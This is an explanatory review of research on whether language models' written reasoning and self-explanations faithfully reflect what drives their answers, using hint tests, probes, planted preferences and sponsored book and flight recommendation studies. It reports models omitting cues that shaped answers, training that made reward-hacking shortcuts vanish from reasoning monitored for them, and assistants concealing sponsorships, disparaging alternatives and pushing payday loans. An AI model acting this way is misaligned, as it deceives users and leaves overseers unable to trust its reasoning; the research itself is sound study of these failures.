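Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have read too much into the hint test. A few paragraphs can't describe everything that happens inside a large neural network, so they think reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They ran other tests on chains of thought that had failed the hint test, mostly using three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

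In one test, researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text must have contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and the highest rate was 60%. In another test, researchers trained the model to forget a single reasoning step, then asked the question again with no written reasoning. If the answer changed for any of the steps, the whole text passed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts that could be tested this way passed, whatever the task or hint.

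These tests are easy to pass. A chain of thought with ten steps has ten chances to pass the forgetting test, and written reasoning can affect the answer while omitting the main factor behind it. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that reasoning which omits a hint has no effect on the answer.

Their next test gave the model more attempts. They generated 128 responses per question and worked out how often at least one response in a group of k would mention the hint. For gemma-3-4b and the professor hint, the figure was close to 90% with 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that much of the silence came from a lack of space. But this measure can't fall as k grows. A model that mentioned the hint in a random 13% of its responses would do so at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time:

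1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

They reply that chance can't explain why the curves for two other hints stayed almost flat, but it can if the model hardly ever mentions those hints. In any case, a shopper reads only one response rather than sixteen.

The best evidence for their view comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the two routes from a cue to an answer. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the hinted option. "Old" reasoning is text the model wrote without the hint, and "new" reasoning is text it wrote with the hint:

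direct effect = p(hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

Suppose an assistant has a 10% chance of picking a certain laptop when the laptop has no badge. If researchers add a badge but paste in the reasoning the assistant wrote without it, the chance is 15%, so the badge's direct effect is 5 points. If they remove the badge but paste in the reasoning the assistant wrote with it, the chance is 60%, so the indirect effect is 50 points. Nearly all of the badge's influence passes through the text, even if the text is only about weight and battery life.

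With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models on all three tasks, although the reasoning texts never mentioned the hint. This effect was sometimes larger than the direct effect. With the metadata hint, which gives the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger, as one would expect if the reasoning were partly an afterthought. They repeated some of the tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and on Qwen-3-32B, with mixed results. For Qwen-3-32B, reasoning written with the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

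One weakness of the study is that it relied on an inaccurate language model to decide whether a text mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the mentions the model reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava therefore reran the first two tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that when a chain of thought leaves out a hint, the rest of it can still affect the answer. In the example of the badged laptop, the assistant did follow its argument about weight and battery life, but it wrote that argument because of the badge. If the badge had been on another light laptop, the shopper would have got an equally sincere-looking case for that one. Leaving out the badge matters because, like the hotel site's silence about commission, it hides what would have changed the recommendation. Zaman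 and Srivastava also call the hint test a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence, which is most of what a person judging a recommendation wants to know.

### Deleting and altering steps

A tester can also edit the reasoning and let the model continue from there. Suppose an assistant has written that laptop A weighs 1.1 kg, that laptop B weighs 1.6 kg, and that A is better because the user travels a lot. The tester can cut the text off after the weights and ask for an answer, delete the remark about travel, or change 1.1 kg to 2.1 kg. If the recommendation changes, it depended on the part the tester changed.

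Lanham and colleagues used tests like these on Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). According to Young's summary, the influence of the reasoning on the answer varied widely between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that cutting or deleting steps tests whether the model needs its reasoning, while inserting an error tests whether faulty reasoning constrains what comes next. The paper's main claim is that the difficulty of the task shapes the role the reasoning plays.

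An edit that has no effect is hard to interpret. If the assistant still picks A after the tester changes A's weight to 2.1 kg, perhaps weight never mattered, or perhaps the model looked back at the product list and used the correct figure. Deleting one of two good reasons may also change nothing, as when the overdetermined hotel kept its place after its breakfast was removed. When the pick does change, the tester learns that the model uses its written reasoning, but not why it wrote that reasoning, so a test that edits only the text would never reveal the badge's influence.

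Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to tell which steps affect its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* distinguishes how important a step looks from how much it affects the answer, and notes that most earlier tests produced only a single result for a whole response. A step's position in the text may be one clue to its influence. Young cites work by Ye and colleagues which found that reasoning influences the answer less and less after about 70% to 85% of its length.

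### Settling on an answer early

Some of the reasoning may come after the model has in effect decided. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B by stopping at many points in the reasoning and trying to predict the final answer in three ways:

- a probe, which is a small program trained to read the answer from the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs)
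- forced answering, which cuts the reasoning off and makes the model choose at once
- a monitor, which is another language model that reads the reasoning so far and reports whether it has indicated an answer

If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the model is still writing out deliberation that doesn't reveal which answer it will give. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up only later. On the harder GPQA questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually.

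Boppana and colleagues summarize this as the average difference between how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy change. Zero would mean that both improve at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's written reasoning lagged noticeably behind the probe even on the hard questions in GPQA. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

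Some of the apparent deliberation was genuine. The text backtracked or announced a sudden realization almost exclusively in responses where the probe also detected a large shift, although the backtracking didn't reliably occur at the same point as the shift.

A reason that a model gives after settling on an answer can still be right. Probes may also reveal influences that the written reasoning leaves out. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work in which probes predicted the use of hints as accurately as a monitor that read the complete reasoning did.

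Probes require access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use them on most commercial assistants. A crude substitute is to ask the model many times for an immediate pick, then many times for a pick after reasoning, and compare the two sets. If they are nearly the same, the reasoning probably has little effect on the choice, though it might still correctly describe what drove it.

Future models may also do more of their reasoning outside the text they write. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it operate outside the usual sequential thinking. Results from 2025 and early 2026 may not hold for models that use this technique.

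### When training reaches the reasoning

Developers can make written reasoning less informative without meaning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well on a training task without doing it properly) accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. The share of the model's shortcuts missing from the written reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

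Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. Anyone monitoring only the words would have concluded that the training was working. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the words stayed roughly as common as before, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop. The drop occurred in one small run that wasn't part of any model Google released. Google gives this run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

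A company could make the same mistake with a shopping assistant. If it showed customers the model's reasoning and trained the model on their ratings, lines such as "I'll choose this because of the badge" would probably score badly. The model could learn to stop writing such lines while still choosing the badged product.

Training can also lead models to mention hints more often. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model practiced arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time, so it could score about 75% by copying them. Four changes to the training method made the reasoning mention the hints much more often and made the answers depend more on the written reasoning. The second result matters because a model might otherwise learn to add a sentence about the hint that has no connection to how it answers.

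*CRoS* (2026) gives an example in which seven models, trained in different ways, answered a question about a number sequence. All were correct without a hint but switched to a wrong answer when given one. Only two mentioned the hint, including the model trained with the paper's own method, while the others justified the wrong answer without it. That model's answer was still wrong, so its reasoning would have shown a reader why the answer was unreliable but not what the correct answer was.

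### From exam questions to laptops

The hint test carries over to recommendations quite easily. It works without a correct answer because it only requires the choice to switch, so a tester can replace the professor with a badge, a "bestseller" label or a remark that the assistant recommended this laptop last week. As in the paired tests, the tester needs to run each version many times.

The percentages from these studies don't apply to badges. A hint in the studies names an answer, and following it usually means giving up a better one. A badge is a weaker cue, and it can be a good reason to choose a laptop if the shop awards it for low return rates. An assistant might mention a badge more often than an answer it wasn't supposed to have because using a badge is acceptable, or less often because a badge seems too minor.

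Unfaithful reasons are probably harder to catch in recommendations than in exam answers. A model has to write something false or illogical to defend a wrong exam answer, and a doctor might spot the problem with the catheter explanation. But when five laptops are all decent, an assistant can argue for the one with the badge using only true facts, so checking its reasons against the product pages would find no errors.

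It is less clear how often an assistant settles on a product early. Choosing a laptop for a student may resemble the easy questions in *Reasoning Theater*, since a model can name a plausible laptop immediately. Comparing costs over three years is more like the hard questions. Testers should try both kinds of request before judging an assistant's reasoning in general.

The closest evidence on choices without a single correct answer comes from Arcuschin and colleagues, who studied hiring, loans and admissions and found that the reasoning rarely cited some of the factors that shifted decisions. They also report a more favorable result for factors that at least one model used without citing. In 83% of the cases where they found no hidden bias in another model for one of these factors, the reason was that the model cited the factor too often to count as hiding it. For example, fluency in Spanish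 raised a candidate's chances by 4 percentage points with QwQ-32B, which seldom cited it in its reasoning, while the other six models cited it often enough for the pipeline to drop it. Some of those citations may have been denials, which the pipeline also counts, so the 83% is an upper limit on how often the reasoning was open about a factor's influence.

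## Testing whether a model can report its own decision weights

In the tests so far, researchers had to work out from the outside what drove a model's choice, and they could have missed something. They can avoid much of this uncertainty by training preferences into a model and then asking it to report them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

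### Planting preferences and asking about them

The experiment has six steps:

1. Invent 100 characters who each make one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height.
2. Give each character a random weight from −100 to 100 for each attribute. A negative weight means that less is better.
3. Fine-tune the model (train it further) on 50 choices per character. The examples show which option the character prefers but never the weights.
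4. Have the model make 50 new choices for each character, and estimate from these the weights it actually uses.
5. In separate conversations, show the model more pairs of options and ask how heavily it weights each attribute, without letting it state a choice. Average ten such reports for each character.
6. Calculate the correlation between the reported weights and the estimated ones.

The estimates in step 4 come from logistic regression, which finds the weights w that best fit the model's choices under this formula:

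P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ wᵢ × dᵢ))

Here dᵢ is the difference between A and B on attribute i, divided by the attribute's full range. Step 4 matters because fine-tuning is imperfect, and a faithful report should give the weights the model uses even if they aren't the ones the researchers intended. The intended weights and the weights the models used were close, with a correlation of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

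The reports were less accurate. Their correlation with the weights the models used was 0.54 for GPT-4o (95% interval 0.47 to 0.62) and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini (0.42 to 0.59).

### What a correlation of 0.54 looks like

These invented weights for an apartment have a correlation of 0.54:

| Attribute | Weight in the model's choices | Weight the model reports |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 100 | 70 |
| Quiet | 60 | −20 |
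| Natural light | 20 | 55 |
| Ceiling height | −40 | 30 |
| Closeness to shops | −90 | −30 |

The report correctly ranks floor area first and gives the right direction for shops. But it gives the wrong direction for quiet and ceiling height, and greatly overstates the weight of natural light.

Suppose apartment A is quieter than B by half the range, B has more natural light by 30% of the range, and they are otherwise identical. Under the model's real weights, A scores higher by 60 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.3 = 24, so the model will probably pick A. But anyone relying on the reported weights would expect it to pick B, because A scores 26.5 lower under those.

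Over many random pairs, the two sets of weights would give the same apartment the higher score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The share of disagreements is roughly the angle between the two sets of weights, treated as vectors, divided by 180°, and here the angle is about 57°. A correlation of 0.75 would raise the agreement rate to about 77%.

Plunkett and colleagues report a correlation of 0.54 across all 500 weights, five for each of 100 characters. That could come from fairly good reports on every character, or from excellent reports on some and useless ones on others. With only five weights per character, random guesses would reach 0.54 for a given character about one time in six, so a good match for a single character proves little. The researchers also averaged ten reports, which removes some random error, so a user who asks once would usually get a less accurate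 answer.

### Ruling out good guesses

A model could appear to report its own weights when it is only describing what people usually want in a condo. Random weights prevent this, because Macbeth is as likely to prefer small condos with low ceilings as large ones with high ceilings. Asking for the weights in a separate conversation prevents the model from inferring them from its earlier choices.

If fine-tuning left some of a model's ordinary preferences in place, the model could guess those using common sense. To test this, Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices. The original models' answers correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the fine-tuned models' weights, so guessing explains very little of the result.

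### Training on accurate reports

The team then trained the models to report their weights more accurately. They showed each model the correct weights for 50 of the characters and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The correlation rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini, not far below what Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The team used the random weights they had planted as the correct answers, not the weights each model ended up with, because those might have taught the models to report common-sense preferences left over from before the planting.

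The improvement carried over to choices the researchers had not trained the models to make. With 100 new characters, the models had to rely on their own ideas about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Training on reports about the old characters raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

These figures are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the 0.54, because here the weights aren't random. Common sense can shape both the choice of cereal and the report, so they may agree even if the model has no access to how it chose. The training may also have cleared up a misunderstanding. A model asked how "heavily" it weighted noise might answer 80, meaning that noise mattered a lot, when the expected answer was −80. Examples would correct this without improving the model's self-knowledge. A useful control would be to train a different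 model on the same examples and see whether it can report GPT-4o's weights equally well.

### The right answer by a separate route

A model can report its decision weights accurately even if the report doesn't depend on them. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025), Morris and Plunkett, two members of the original team, explain how this could happen. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might make the model pick quiet condos and, separately, make it more likely to write a high number next to "quiet". The choices and the number would both be correct, but if the choices later changed, the number might stay the same. Morris and Plunkett compare this to a person who correctly says they used a mental shortcut, but only because they have read that most people use it.

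Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, say the experiment has strong controls against guessing. They add that Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge the reports may come from stored knowledge rather than from monitoring the decision.

Training on accurate reports could make this problem worse. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report their own internal signals. The reports were accurate under normal conditions but correlated only weakly with the signals when the researchers changed the signals directly. A different training objective fixed most of this. The signals included the activity of single neurons, which is very different from a preference about condos, but the result shows that a report can be accurate without depending on what it describes.

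This matters a lot if something later changes how the assistant chooses, but less to someone who only wants to know its current decision weights.

### Newer models learn the choices first

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on two newer families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma 4. In one training run of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, an early version of the model had already learned the choices well, with a correlation of 0.82 between planted and estimated weights, but its reports were poor, with a correlation of 0.25. Later in the run, the correlations were 0.92 for choices and 0.83 for reports, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

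The 0.83 is probably near the upper end of what this method produces, because the researchers tried 15 combinations of training settings and kept the one that did best on choices and reports together. With standard settings, all five Qwen3 models tested learned the choices, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report its weights. For reasons the researchers can't fully explain, the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations, so their reports tended to be the reverse of what they did. Among the Gemma 4 models, only some runs of the 31-billion-parameter model produced accurate reports. In all other runs where the model had learned the choices well, the correlation was 0.3 or lower.

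Retraining a shopping assistant on customers' purchases could therefore change what it recommends well before its stated reasons reflect the change, if they ever do. Accurate self-reports from one version don't guarantee accurate self-reports from the next, even if both versions choose equally well.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for evidence that models' choices and reports are connected. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character. One model in each pair reported accurately and the other didn't. The researchers then estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The overlap between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean identical patterns. This is some evidence that the accurate models don't use separate mechanisms to choose and to report. But some inaccurate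 models scored as high as some accurate ones, so the measure can't settle whether a particular model's report is trustworthy.

### Preferences that nobody planted

Planted weights might be easier to report than ordinary ones, since a model has just learned them from thousands of tidy examples. Before any training on reports, GPT-4o scored 0.54 on planted weights and 0.46 on ordinary ones, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.50 and 0.40. The real gap may be larger, because common sense can help a model guess its ordinary weights but not the planted ones, which are random.

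Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested ordinary preferences in eight settings of four models, including GPT-5-mini. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. After each choice, the model named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers estimated the attributes' weights from 400 problems for each topic and used them to predict the choice and its main driver in 100 new ones. The main driver was the attribute that contributed most to the predicted option's lead.

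The estimated weights predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the models named the main driver predicted by those weights only 61.0% of the time. This second rate varied from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policies, each at one reasoning setting. The models almost never named a deliberately irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging.

The 61% match rate probably understates how well the models did. When the predicted choice was wrong, the supposed driver favored the option the model had rejected, so a sensible answer couldn't match it. If all the matches came from the 80.4% of cases where the prediction was right, the models named the driver in about 76% of those cases. Some of the remaining mismatches may come from near ties between two attributes. Even so, a user who asks for the single main reason would often get a secondary one.

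### Does the explanation help predict the next choice?

Most assistants give their reasons in sentences, which are hard to correlate with decision weights. Researchers can instead test whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a changed version of the question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this counterfactual simulation. The observer sees the original question, the model's answer and its explanation before making the prediction. If an assistant says it chose an apartment "mainly because it is quiet", the observer should predict a different choice when the apartment becomes noisy.

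Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover. In most cases the two questions differed in one or two details, such as a patient's age. Five other language models acted as observers and made each prediction with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

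normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average.

Much of the benefit of explanations did not depend on a model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones from models in a different family that had given the same answer (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example). The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so the substitutes provided roughly 88% to 95% of the benefit. The models' own explanations helped slightly more, so the models narrowly pass a test close to the one Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people.

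Although the average gain was 30%, all five observers made the wrong prediction for between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive straight on and kill four men, and making it swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

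*From Plausible to Actionable* objects that tests that alter a model's inputs can mistake random variation, or sensitivity to trivial changes in wording, for unfaithfulness. Mayne and colleagues checked how much random variation mattered for two models. An observer who knew the most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with actual gains of about 35% for both. Random variation therefore explains less than half of the shortfall.

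The observers are another source of error. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used language models as observers to predict how a text classifier would label biographies, film reviews and other texts. On several datasets, the observers were right over 70% of the time when they were given only the task and the label names. They seemed to classify the texts themselves, and explanations changed their predictions little. Mayne and colleagues subtract the accuracy observers reach without an explanation, so the explanation isn't credited for predictions they could already make. But a good explanation that the observers ignored would still score low.

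People may benefit less from a model's explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 answers in 700, which may be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. When language models made the predictions, on the full set of questions, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a strong model and about 30 for a weak one. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

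*From Plausible to Actionable* suggests treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to check rather than as accounts of how it decided. That works for "this apartment is quiet", which a buyer can verify by visiting, but it doesn't help a buyer who wants to know how to change their request to get a different recommendation. That buyer needs a faithful explanation, meaning one that matches what drove the recommendation, and the paper warns that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

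Developers can also train models directly to predict their own behavior. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent investigate odd behavior in ordinary conversations by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a line of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The team used thousands of such results to train two Qwen models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behavior. Both improved, even on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. Earlier methods had often failed to carry over to new kinds of prompts. One by Hase and Potts gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on ordinary test questions.

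In a separate comparison, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to predict the other as accurately as itself, so the improvement doesn't seem to require inside knowledge. Training on written explanations worked less well than training on yes-or-no predictions. The resulting explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because many of their confident, specific claims about what would change the answer were wrong.

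## Testing recommendations that a sponsor has influenced

Researchers testing stated reasons usually start by trying to find out what drove the recommendation. With sponsorship, they can create the influence themselves by picking products at random, telling the assistant to favor them, and reading the reasons it gives. Because the promoted products were picked at random, they are on average no better than the others, so any extra enthusiasm for them comes from the instruction. For example, the assistant might recommend a promoted novel by saying, "You'll love this because you enjoy slow-burning mysteries." That may be true of the book and the reader, but it leaves out the instruction that led the assistant to single out that book.

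Random choice also provides a baseline. If one book in five is sponsored, people who aren't influenced will pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time, and anything above that is the sponsor's effect. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence in the same way:

influence = P(product chosen, with promotion) − P(product chosen, without promotion)

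### Two thousand people choose a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each participant chose one book from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it. Some used an ordinary search engine, and the others talked to an assistant running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2. Each time the assistant searched the catalog, it received the five titles closest to its query, and the software randomly made one of them sponsored. A fifth of the search engine's results were also sponsored.

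| Condition | How the system treated sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | Listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | Showed them first and argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with disclosure | Did the same, but with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
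| Chat, concealed persuasion | Argued for them while hiding the intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement alone had little effect. The search figure was not significantly above 20%, and the figure for chat with placement was not significantly above the search figure. Telling the model to persuade customers raised the chat figure by another 34 percentage points, with no significant difference among the five models. Compared with the 20% baseline, the promotion caused at least two thirds of the sponsored choices in the persuasion condition. The other customers who chose a sponsored book might have picked it anyway.

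The rate was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reported standard errors are compatible with anything from no benefit to a drop of about 12 points, so this result doesn't show that labels are useless. The first three conditions also ran in January 2026 and the last two in February, so the people being compared were recruited a few weeks apart.

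The researchers measured detection by asking participants whether the system had been biased and, if so, which books it had favored. Each participant's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Participants had more trouble noticing the steering than identifying the sponsored books. In the persuasion condition, 22.3% reported bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. With concealed persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, and 68.0% of the books they named were sponsored.

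A score of 35.1% seems surprisingly low for people who were shown labels. They may have seen the labels without thinking of them as a sign of bias. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to the assistant's arguments.

### A book or a dollar

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants created genuine conviction, since persuaded customers kept their books as often as the others did. That conclusion seems too strong, because the average book in the catalog cost $7.40 and more than 60% of people in every condition gave theirs up for a dollar. Few can have been strongly attached to their choice. People who had used an assistant were more satisfied with the experience, but no more confident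 that the book suited them.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping the book fell by 1.2 points after search, which could be chance, by 3.2 points after chat with placement, and by about 5 points in each persuasion condition. When roughly 35% had kept the book, a 5-point drop means about one in seven of them changed their minds. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels. Perhaps they had learned much less from the labels than from the debriefing, or perhaps hearing about an experiment on manipulation made people less willing to keep the book, regardless of what they already knew.

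### What the assistants said about the other books

To find out how the assistants persuaded people, two researchers read samples of the conversations and drew up a list of eleven strategies. Three language models then looked for these in every chat from the persuasion conditions, and a strategy counted only if all three found it. In the persuasion condition without labels, the assistants treated sponsored books differently in several ways:

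- They used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often than for other books.
- They tied the book to the user's own tastes 65 points more often.
- They made claims about its reputation that the catalog couldn't confirm 43 points more often.
- They added caveats or warnings 55 points less often.
- They gave a flat, minimal description 42 points less often.

Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. Outright false praise was rare, with a difference of only 3 points between sponsored and other books. In the chats with placement alone, the language for the two groups hardly differed, which confirms that the instruction caused the gap.

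The gap in references to the user's tastes is the clearest sign that the assistant's reasons were unfaithful. All five books matched the assistant's query, and the sponsored one matched no better on average. A reason such as "it suits your taste" helps explain why the book was among the five, but not why the assistant recommended it over the other four.

Making the other books look worse was more closely associated with customers choosing a sponsored book than praise was. Customers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant attached caveats to all the other books and none of the sponsored ones than when it spread the caveats evenly. The figure was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for references to the customer's tastes. Someone who checks only the reasons given for the recommended book would therefore miss much of the steering. These are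 correlations, because the assistants chose their strategies to fit each conversation.

The experiments can't show how much of the effect came from the unfaithful reasons, because the instruction to persuade also changed the emphasis each book received and the choice of which book to promote. Concealed persuasion was 20.5 points less effective than open persuasion. Adjusting for the eleven strategies reduced this gap to 8.8 points, and adding measures of style, such as word count, reduced it to 1.7. But the adjustment relies on the same correlations, and longer descriptions have more room for both praise and invented reasons. The disclosure condition doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons either, because the label appeared alongside the persuasive reasons instead of replacing them.

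### A sponsored flight at twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when helping the sponsor costs the user money. They describe seven conflicts of interest, including recommending a more expensive product, hiding a product's flaws and promoting a harmful service. In most of their tests, the model worked for a flight-booking site. Its system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and is normally hidden from users, suggested giving priority to certain airlines. The researchers chose these airlines at random for each trial.

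In the first test, the model was asked to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. The user's apparent wealth therefore often influenced the recommendation too, and a faithful reason would have to include it.

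In a follow-up, the prompt stated the user's wealth, w, and the airline's commission rate, r. Wu and colleagues fitted this formula to the recommendations:

P(sponsored flight) = σ(α + β × (cₙ − cₛ)/w + γ × r × cₛ)

Here cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and the other flight, and σ converts any number into a probability. α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is its sensitivity to the extra cost relative to the user's wealth, and γ is its sensitivity to the commission. An extra $600 is 60% of the wealth of someone with $1,000, but 0.3% for someone with $200,000. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. For some models, the explanation "the airline pays us 20%" would be true but would exaggerate the importance of the rate, because a 1% commission might have produced the same recommendation. Models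 that nearly always recommended the sponsored flight had little room to recommend it more often when the commission was higher.

In the second test, which covered disclosure, the user had already picked a cheaper flight from another airline and asked the model to book it. Grok 4.1 Fast always brought up the sponsored flight, and GPT-5.1 did so about 94% of the time when it reasoned first. Wu and colleagues found no false statements from any model about either flight's price, duration or stops. But when the models brought up the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out the price 21% of the time.

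Whether a model discloses a sponsorship is a poor guide to how strongly it favors the sponsor. Claude 4.5 Opus concealed the sponsorship in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on the user and whether it reasoned first, but described the sponsored flight more favorably than the requested one in at most 4%. Grok 4.1 Fast concealed the sponsorship in only 35% to 38% of cases but described the sponsored flight more favorably in at least 93%. A tester who measured only disclosure would prefer Grok, though its users were more likely to get a biased comparison. A test also needs a run of the same prompt without the sponsorship, because an assistant might sometimes suggest another flight anyway.

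Another test involved recommendations that could do more harm than an expensive flight. The sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, and the user was in financial trouble. The system prompt told the model to promote the lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended them, but the other nine models tested did so at least 60% of the time.

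### Repeating the test, and a simple defense

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the expensive sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0%, so the problem isn't limited to the models in the original study.

They also found that the disclosure rate is easy to mismeasure. In their first attempt, the language model that judged the responses could read the tested models' hidden reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. The judge counted this as disclosure, so the concealment rate came out at 3%, when the original study had led them to expect about 96%. A mention in hidden reasoning can help an auditor, but it doesn't inform the customer. When the judge saw only the text meant for the user, concealment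 averaged 72% across the ten open models.

Sponsored recommendations nearly disappeared when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, falling from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53.0% to zero in the OpenAI models. Telling a model to put the customer first was less reliable. Wu and colleagues found that this improved many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often. A table probably works well for flights because it puts the two prices side by side. It might help less with novels, where the difference is mostly a matter of taste.

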